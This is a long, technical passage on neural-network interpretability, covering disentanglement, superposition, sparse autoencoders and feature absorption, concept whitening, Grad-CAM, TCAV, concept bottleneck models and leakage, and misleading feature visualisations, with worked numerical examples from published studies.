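A network can separate its classes perfectly without finding anything that the members of each class share, so class separation is not a form of abstraction. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, and standard image classifiers still learned to predict all of these labels. The last hidden layer of such a network must separate the random classes linearly, since the output layer is linear. In 2021 Zhihui Zhu and colleagues found that large enough networks also reach neural collapse on random labels. A frog, a truck and a ship with the same label then have almost the same internal representation, although they have only the label in common.

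This representation is very abstract in one sense, because it ignores every difference between the members of a class. But this invariance holds only for the images whose labels the network has memorised. The representation does not correspond to any human category, and it cannot help to classify a new image. Good separation of the training data is therefore not evidence of semantic abstraction.

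Separation of new images is better evidence, because a network can achieve it only by detecting something the training images and the new ones share. This shared feature could be a texture, for example, rather than the concept people have in mind. Separation also does not show how many steps the network took to compute the feature, or which simpler algorithm its computation follows, so it is weak evidence of abstraction in the compositional and causal senses.

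Random labels can still be used to test for general concepts if each label applies to a whole object and not to a single image. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a test that groups a layer's responses to all the views of one object into a single set and randomly assigns each set to one of two classes. The test measures how many objects can be included before a linear classifier is likely to fail to separate the classes. A layer that had only memorised individual images would do badly, because all the views of an object have to fall on the same side of the boundary.

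## Separating factors and features mixed in one layer

A layer can separate every class and still mix the properties that distinguish them. Suppose a network sorts pictures into red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The table shows a hidden layer whose two units compute c + s and c − s.

| Object | Colour c | Shape s | Unit 1: c + s | Unit 2: c − s |
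|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue square | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The four internal representations are the corners of a square, so a straight line can separate any class from the other three. But changing just the colour or just the shape of an object changes both units. When unit 1 is 0, the object could be either colour and either shape. Both properties still have directions in activation space, since the sum of the units is 2c and their difference is 2s. A probe trained on colour labels could find the colour direction. Finding such directions is much harder without labels, or when a layer encodes more properties than it has units.

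### Units that cannot predict each other

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way to separate properties without labels. Each unit has a predictor, a small network that predicts the unit's activity from the activities of all the other units. The units learn to make these predictions fail. If two units detect the same thing, each is easy to predict from the other, so training pushes them to detect different things. The SIR method does not discourage duplicates and can produce ten copies of one detector.

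If yᵢ(p) is the activity of unit i for input p, and Pᵢ(p) is the output of its predictor, the units and the predictors compete over the same quantity,

V = ½ Σ (Pᵢ(p) − yᵢ(p))²,

added up over all units and inputs. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the units' weights fixed and adjust the predictors to make V smaller. In one version, this step takes five sweeps through the training inputs.
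2. Keep the predictors fixed and adjust the units' weights to make V larger, using back-propagation through the predictors.

The goal is a factorial code, in which the units are statistically independent but together still identify the input. Schmidhuber conjectured that such a code, when one exists, maximizes V, but he could justify this only in special cases.

Independent units do not always correspond to separate properties. Suppose red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles are equally common. One unit could encode the colour while the other turns on for red squares and blue circles. Each unit is then on half the time, and neither helps predict the other. There are 24 ways to give the four objects different two-digit binary codes. All 24 are factorial, meaning that the units are independent, but only eight use one unit for colour and the other for shape.

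Unequal frequencies can rule out the alternatives. In one of Schmidhuber's tests, four patterns occurred with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. Our objects would have these frequencies if a third of them were red and, independently, a third were square. For nine inputs in these proportions, V is 2 if one unit encodes colour and the other shape. V is only 1.9 if the second unit instead turns on for red squares and blue circles, because each unit then helps to predict the other. Training found a factorial code in seven of ten runs, but in the other three the code did not identify the input.

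The method also depends on the units being binary. In the layer from the table, unit 2 is 0 whenever unit 1 is 2 or −2, so the units are not independent. But when unit 1 is 0, unit 2 is equally often 2 and −2, which average to 0. The best prediction of unit 2 is therefore always 0, and the predictor cannot use the dependence. Schmidhuber acknowledges this weakness for graded units and mainly aims for binary codes. The experiments used at most 16 simple patterns, and training sometimes stopped at a poor solution.

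### The β-VAE

Most later methods for finding factors without labels use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. For each number, the encoder gives a mean and a variance. The network then draws a random value from the normal distribution with that mean and variance and passes it to the decoder. As Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, explain, the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, maximises the average of

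log p(x|z) − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the input and z is the list of random values. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty for the difference between q, the encoder's distribution for this input, and p, a fixed distribution in which all the coordinates are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A coordinate with mean μ and variance σ² adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the KL term.

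In a β-VAE, a coordinate with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 adds nothing to the penalty, but it is pure noise. A coordinate with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 is precise, but it adds 2.3 when β is 1 and 9.2 when β is 4. Using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. An ordinary VAE has a β of 1, and higher values limit how much information the representation can carry. One argument for the method is that this limit makes the network mainly encode the factor that matters most for reconstruction.

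Averaged over all inputs, the KL term equals the information that z contains about x plus the divergence of z's overall distribution from p. Raising β therefore makes the coordinates more independent but also discards information about x. "Disentangling by Factorising", which introduced the later method FactorVAE, argues that discarding this information is neither necessary nor desirable. FactorVAE therefore adds a penalty only for dependence between coordinates.

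### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that independence is not enough to identify the factors. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, determine every image, and each has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define

a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2.

The probability of a pair (a, b) depends only on a² + b², which equals a′² + b′². The new factors therefore have the same distribution as the old ones and are also independent. A process that produces images from a and b can produce the same images, with the same probabilities, as one that uses a′ and b′, so a method that uses only images cannot determine which pair produced them. If its coordinates match a and b, each coordinate is a mixture of a′ and b′, the same kind of mixture as in the colour-and-shape table.

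The theorem covers any number of independent continuous factors greater than one, whatever their distributions. The proof constructs the mixed factors in four steps:

1. Replace the value of each factor with its percentile, so that all the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the value at that percentile of a normal distribution.
3. Rotate or reflect the resulting vector with a matrix that has no zero entries, so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
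4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which gives each new factor the distribution of the original it replaces.

Infinitely many matrices work in step 3, so infinitely many sets of factors are equally good. A method therefore needs further assumptions that suit the data. One is Schmidhuber's requirement that codes be binary, which helped to single out colour and shape when the frequencies were unequal. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, and that this structure might lead a method to the right factors in practice.

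Locatello and colleagues tested whether this happens by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors. They tried six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random starts for each combination. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest.

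Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the good models without labels. When they used labels to choose the settings on one set of images and applied those settings to another, the resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one only 59% of the time, judged by the same score. Models with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples for a later task. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this last result, since the methods had not reliably produced disentangled representations.

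### Aligning axes with labelled concepts

Labels can determine the right rotation. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, used labels to give chosen concepts their own axes in a hidden layer. Their method first whitens the layer by subtracting the average activity and then multiplying by a matrix that makes the units uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Any rotation preserves these properties, which leaves the same freedom that the impossibility proof relies on. Concept whitening uses this freedom to turn the first axis towards examples of the first concept, the second towards examples of the second, and so on, while keeping the axes at right angles.

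In the colour-and-shape layer, the two units are already uncorrelated, so whitening only divides their activities by √2. A rotation of 45° then puts colour on one axis and shape on the other.

Most training steps improve the classifier and leave the rotation fixed. After every 20 batches of images, one step adjusts only the rotation, using examples labelled with concepts. These examples can come from a separate dataset, so the images for the main task need no concept labels.

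Chen and colleagues took networks already trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, replaced a batch normalization layer with concept whitening, and trained them for one more pass through the data. The table shows the percentage of images for which the network's top prediction was correct, averaged over several runs and layers.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with batch normalization | 53.6 | 53.3 |
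| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The largest loss was 0.6 percentage points. The small gains for two networks may come from the extra training.

Chen and colleagues also measured the similarity between representations of different concepts, divided by the similarity within each concept. In the 16th layer of an ordinary ResNet-18, this ratio was 0.94, so representations of different concepts pointed in almost the same direction. Concept whitening reduced the ratio to 0.35, while training an ordinary layer to classify the concepts reduced it only to 0.85. Training a layer to classify concepts therefore does not ensure that it represents them along separate directions.

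An axis may still not encode the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background. That layer cannot recognise airplanes, so training aligned the axis with the best available substitute. In the 16th layer, the top images did show airplanes. The method also makes all axes uncorrelated, which does not suit concepts that often occur together, such as airplanes and sky. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing correlations within groups of related axes.

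### More features than dimensions

In two dimensions, a rotation can give each of two properties its own axis, but it cannot do this for three. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which they call superposition.

The simplest symmetrical example has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart:

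W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the internal representation is h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃. To read feature 1, the next layer can take the dot product of h with W₁. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5, so the result is

x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃.

The last two terms are interference from the other features. A ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, can remove some of it.

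| Features present, each with strength 1 | Internal representation | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present. With two, only the right features register, but at half strength, and with all three, every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each occurs in half of inputs, 57% do.

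Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. With five features in two dimensions, the solution depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, because interference always increased the loss more than storing extra features reduced it.

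Interference can be much weaker in high-dimensional spaces than in the triangle, because the number of directions nearly perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition would explain why many units respond to unrelated things, such as the unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, all three features change the first coordinate and two also change the second. But Elhage and colleagues used artificial data with known features, and they say it is very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

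### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores sparse features in superposition, we might recover them by finding a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from which a few at a time can rebuild the layer's activity. A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary. For an activity vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(Ax + a) and x̂ = Df + d,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. A and D are matrices of weights, and a and d are biases. Each column of D is the direction of one dictionary entry, and f lists how active each entry is. Training minimises

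|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few entries at a time. A larger λ gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction.

Training takes the following steps:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of data and record the activity of one layer. The original network's weights stay fixed.
2. Encode a batch of these activity vectors as f and rebuild them as x̂.
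3. Calculate the loss and adjust A, D and the biases by back-propagation.
4. Rescale each column of D to length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could evade the penalty by making the columns longer and the activities smaller.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many batches, then look for what the inputs that activate each entry have in common.

For the triangle, the ideal dictionary contains W₁, W₂ and W₃. If only feature 1 is present, the encoder can compute the input's dot products with these directions, which are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU leaves only the first entry active. But the penalty makes this activity too small. The loss for an activity of f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active entries.

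As described earlier, Gorton's sparse autoencoders found curve features in the vision model InceptionV1 at orientations that no single unit covers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries of different sizes on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, where each activity vector has 768 numbers. They tested each dictionary by replacing the layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted text. The last column of the table shows the results on a scale where 0% is the model's performance with the layer's activity set to zero and 100% is the original model's performance.

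| Entries in the dictionary | Average number active | Squared error | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

About 44 dictionary entries at a time are thus enough to preserve most of the information the model uses from this layer. But a dictionary can reconstruct activity well even if its entries aren't the features the network uses.

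### Absorbed features and nested dictionaries

An entry may appear to encode a simple property but miss some of the inputs that have it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B while the model named the first letters of words. One entry responded to most words that start with S, but not to "short". An entry for that word was active instead.

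The "short" entry also carried the first-letter information. Its direction aligned with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as well as the main entry's did, but it was about five times as active. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other entry. This effect vanished when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that encoded "starts with S".

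Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activity for "short" is then p + w. Two entries, one for each direction, can rebuild it with an activity of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single entry in the direction (p + w)/√2 can rebuild it with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined entry always represents the word correctly, and the general "starts with S" entry can stay off for it.

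Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an entry to detect deception, for example, because the entry might not activate in particular cases.

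Nested dictionaries, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, partly remedy absorption. During training, the first entries must reconstruct the activity by themselves, then a larger set that includes them must do so, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up all the reconstruction errors. Suppose the smallest set has an entry for "starts with S" but none for "short". For the activity p + w, the set's squared error is 1 if the S entry is active and 2 if it is not. Keeping the entry off therefore adds 1 to the error but reduces the penalty by only 0.59λ, so it raises the loss unless λ is very large. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, nested dictionaries reduced absorption but reconstructed activity slightly less well.

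Nesting assumes that general features should come before specific ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists nesting among several designs that impose some organisation on the features. It concludes that the value of such a design depends on whether it captures the distinction being studied.

### No single correct dictionary

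Leask and colleagues found evidence that dictionaries are incomplete and that their entries can be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features.

One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add entries from a larger one. If an added entry improves the reconstruction, it contains information that the smaller dictionary missed. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

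Larger dictionaries also combine features instead of only adding new ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and use two for every object. A larger one can have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per object. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information. With two colours and two shapes, as in our example, both dictionaries have four entries, so the penalty favours the mixed one even at the same size. Sparsity can therefore undo the separation of factors that disentanglement is meant to achieve.

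To find such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. It described each of the first autoencoder's 49,152 directions using about four of its own 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the first one's directions, so the parts it found do not fully account for many of them.

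Leask and colleagues still recommend using sparse autoencoders, but suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. We therefore cannot use a dictionary to determine how many features a layer has. As in the impossibility theorem, the activity alone does not determine how to divide it up, and the result depends partly on the method's assumptions.

Some properties may not fit a list of separate directions. Leask and colleagues cite work in which GPT-2's activity for the days of the week forms a circle. A dictionary with a separate entry for each day would not show that Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday.

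### Random networks and simple probes

Another criticism is that sparse autoencoders can find readable features in networks that have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings the overall scores were similar to those for trained transformers. This is likely because the text itself has structure. A random layer still gives different words different vectors, so an entry can respond to one word or a group of related words.

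This result mainly discredits the scores. A good match between an entry and its description is not evidence that training created the feature, but trained networks may still contain features that random ones lack. Researchers can check by training a dictionary on a copy of the network with random weights. They can also change an entry's activity and see whether the network's output changes as expected. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend making such changes without altering the part of the layer's activity, x, that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If f and f′ are the lists of entry activities before and after the change, this means replacing x with x + D(f′ − f) instead of with a new reconstruction.

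Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods when the property of interest is known in advance. In one comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, classifiers that used dictionary entries appeared to beat those that used the original activities. Much of the advantage disappeared when the classifiers using the original activities had a better way to combine information from all the tokens in a text.

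The gap was larger in a test of controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B writes in. The simple method finds a direction by subtracting the average activity for some texts from the average for others. It scored 84.5 with the original activities and 42.3 with dictionary entries, on a measure that combined use of the right language with relevance of the answer. The two versions changed different layers, though, so the dictionary may not explain the whole difference.

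Sparse autoencoders learn their dictionaries without labels, so unlike probes, they can suggest properties that nobody was looking for. This is a good reason to use them for exploration and then test what they suggest with probes and interventions, but it does not justify preferring them to probes when labels are available.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Research has since moved from showing that dictionaries contain readable entries to testing how useful those entries are. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims: that a method recovers the true features, that people can describe the entries accurately, that the network uses them, and that they help with a task. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for another. For instance, an entry can be useful for controlling a model even if the model does not normally use it that way.

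Researchers can test the first claim directly only on artificial data, where the true features are known. In one experiment with 128 features, a method that keeps a fixed number of entries active recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 and 23.4% when it kept 50. Another method recovered all of them when its assumptions about how often features occur were right, and 3.9% when they were wrong. Nobody knows the right settings for a real language model, so these results give little reason to trust any particular dictionary as a complete list of the model's features.

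Some researchers are also reconsidering the encoder. A sparse autoencoder applies the same quick calculation to every input, whereas the older technique of sparse coding searches for the best combination of dictionary entries for each input. The search can reduce errors in the activities, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that it does not correct a given dictionary whose entries are wrong. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes sparse coding as a way to find concepts more consistently.

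### Fractured and entangled representations

All these methods assume that a layer contains orderly features that we could see if we found the right directions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) challenges this assumption and proposes that ordinary training often produces fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled if properties that should be independent affect each other.

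Suppose a network draws a symmetrical face. It could compute the distance from the centre line once and use it to draw both eyes, so that a change to the eye's shape would affect both sides equally. A fractured network could draw the same face with separate units for the left and right eyes, so a change to the weights could make the eyes differ. If changing the width of the mouth also moved the eyes, the representation would be entangled as well.

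Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Because each network draws a single picture, the activity of every hidden unit can also be displayed as a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and the software randomly varied the networks behind them. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same images.

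The Picbreeder network and the trained network drew practically the same skull, but their hidden layers were very different. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways with no such simple meaning. Looking at a network's output is therefore not enough to tell whether its internal representations are well organised.

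Comparing networks by changing one weight at a time favours those whose features line up with individual units. A trained network might have equally orderly features along other directions, a possibility Kumar and colleagues discuss in an appendix. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because people selected the Picbreeder images over many generations, often without aiming for a particular picture, while gradient descent had one fixed target.

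The larger claim, that such disorder limits how well big models generalise and keep learning, remains a hypothesis. Training a network to draw a single picture does little to encourage reusable features, whereas a language model has to handle many different texts with the same weights. The Dallas experiment described earlier suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses some features, but it also revealed shortcuts, which may mean that the model also stores the same fact in more than one place.

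## What layer features contribute to explaining a decision

Researchers look for orderly features in hidden layers partly because they hope to explain what a network decides. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra". A good explanation might be that a layer encodes stripes and that the stripes raised the score for "zebra". Someone who knew this could predict that the network might also mistake a horse in a striped blanket for a zebra. The argument that layered features make a network explainable has three premises:

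1. People can correctly identify the features that a layer encodes.
2. The network's decision depends on those features.
3. A person who knows the features can predict what the network will do, or correct it when it is wrong.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. For example, a network could encode stripes without using them to recognise zebras. Matching units to labels, as in *Network Dissection*, supports only the first premise, that the network encodes the feature. Tracing a circuit also shows what the feature feeds into.

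### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM turns a convolutional layer into a heat map of the parts of an image that support a given class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start with the gradient of the class's score y at every position of every feature map in the layer. This gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the activity at that position increased. They average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map, add up the weighted maps, and set negative values to zero. If Aₖ is the k-th feature map and Z is its number of positions, then

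αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), and
heat map = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ).

Suppose a layer has two maps with four positions each. One responds to ears and has a value of 4 in the top left, and the other responds to wheels and has a value of 3 in the bottom right. All other values are zero. If the weights for the class "cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −1.2 in the bottom right, so the heat map highlights only the ears. If the weights for "car" are −0.3 and 0.6, the heat map highlights only the wheels, with a value of 1.8.

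Grad-CAM's heat map depends on the layer used to compute it. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved from the last convolutional layer to earlier ones, the heat maps for "tiger cat" located the cat less and less accurately. They attribute this to the smaller receptive fields of earlier layers, which respond to local features. Grad-CAM's use of a single weight for each feature map probably adds to the problem. For example, a feature map for vertical edges may respond to both a cat's stripes and a fence. The stripes may raise the score while the fence lowers it, but Grad-CAM gives both the same weight. This problem does not arise in the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each feature map and then computes the score as a weighted sum of the averages, because the gradient is then the same at every position in a feature map.

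Selvaraju and colleagues usually use the last convolutional layer, which also produced the best-looking heat maps. But the heat map that best locates an object may not best explain the decision. Brendel and Bethge's patch classifiers, for example, often recognised a tench by the fingers of the person holding it. An accurate heat map of such a decision should highlight the fingers rather than the fish.

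### TCAV

A heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the flank of a zebra lights up, the network may be responding to the stripes, the colours or the outline. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to measure the effect of a concept that the user chooses. It takes four steps:

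1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear probe on one layer to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, with length 1.
3. For each image x of a class, calculate the gradient of the class's score h with respect to the layer's activities f(x). Its dot product with v, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, is the rate at which the score changes as the activity moves in the concept's direction.
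4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the proportion of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

For example, suppose a layer has two units with activities a₁ and a₂, the score for "zebra" is 3a₁ − a₂², and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the score is (3, −2a₂), and its dot product with the stripes direction is S = 1.8 − 1.6a₂.

| Zebra photograph | a₂ | S | Effect of more "stripes" on the zebra score |
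|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.48 | raises it |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | raises it |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | raises it |
| 4 | 4 | −4.60 | lowers it |

The TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75, although the average of S is −0.48. The score depends only on the signs of S, so one large negative effect counts no more than a small positive one. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could account for size.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a misleadingly high score for the concept "dotted" in the class "zebra".

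The choice of layer matters here too. In GoogLeNet, stripes influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, whereas the influence of a concept representing people's race on the "ping-pong ball" score grew towards the output. But the method itself causes some differences between layers. If only averages and weighted sums lie between a layer and the class score, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single run can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1. In the example, replacing a₂² with a₂ would make S equal to 1 for all four photographs. Scores from different layers are therefore not directly comparable.

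### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models have concepts built in, whereas TCAV can only work with concepts that the network happens to have learned. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives one hidden layer exactly one unit per named concept, trains each unit to match people's labels for its concept, and computes the output from those units alone. The output is f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from the input x and f predicts the answer from the concepts. A user can change a concept's value and see how the answer changes.

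Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train a model in which g predicts concepts from the input and f predicts the answer from those concepts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, f and g learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. They tested all three on grading arthritis in knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on recognising 200 species of birds, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

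| Training | X-rays: typical error, on a scale from 0 to 3 | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. Koh and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with their true labels, to simulate a radiologist correcting the model. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on x-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error, which suggests that its units did not encode exactly the concepts they were named after.

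A unit can encode more than its concept, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the unit for bone spurs outputs 0.95 when spurs accompany severe arthritis and 0.75 when the arthritis is mild. A reader would interpret both outputs as "bone spur present", but f can use the difference to predict the grade.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) measured leakage by training x-ray models with only one concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models, which estimated the concept from the x-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. They must therefore have passed other information through the single unit. Independent models did not show this advantage.

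Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information to define leakage, which occurs when a learned concept contains more information about the answer, or about the other concepts, than the true concept does. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the unit for grade may also encode signs of spread. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change that information too. Their leakage scores strongly predicted how models responded to corrected concepts.

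According to Parisini and colleagues, training g and f separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept prevents leakage. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about handwritten digits than one might expect. A model without leakage can also be less accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete. The title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates that some researchers defend leakage.

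### Misleading feature visualizations

People often identify a unit's feature by looking at an image optimized to excite it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which such images are unrelated to the unit's behaviour on photographs. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, and trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during optimization. With a large constant k, we can write the rest of their circuit as

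B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

Let k be 100. For a photograph of a feather with F = 5 and D = 0, E is 1, so B is 0 and C is 5. Unit A then has the same activity as the feather unit. During optimization E is 0, so C is 0 and A has the same activity as the donut unit. So the procedure produces a picture of a donut for a unit that responds only to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

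A second trick requires no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units with such negative biases that only this extreme activity could turn them on. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require access to the network, so they matter mainly when someone has a motive to deceive an inspector. Geirhos and colleagues studied an ordinary network, InceptionV1, and compared its activations for photographs of a class with those for images optimized for that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Against photographs of their class, the optimized images scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers and higher only in the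 last third.

They also proved that knowing which images excite a unit most and least does not guarantee good predictions of its response to other inputs. For example, between x = 0 and x = 1, the functions x and x²⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.12. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting from these extremes can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint of the unit's range. This result concerns the worst case, so visualizations could still be useful for most units.

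Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. This does not undermine every identified feature, because the evidence for some, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, does not come from optimized images alone.

### Explanations of random networks

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) on several kinds of saliency map, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that matter for the output. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained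 on the true labels.

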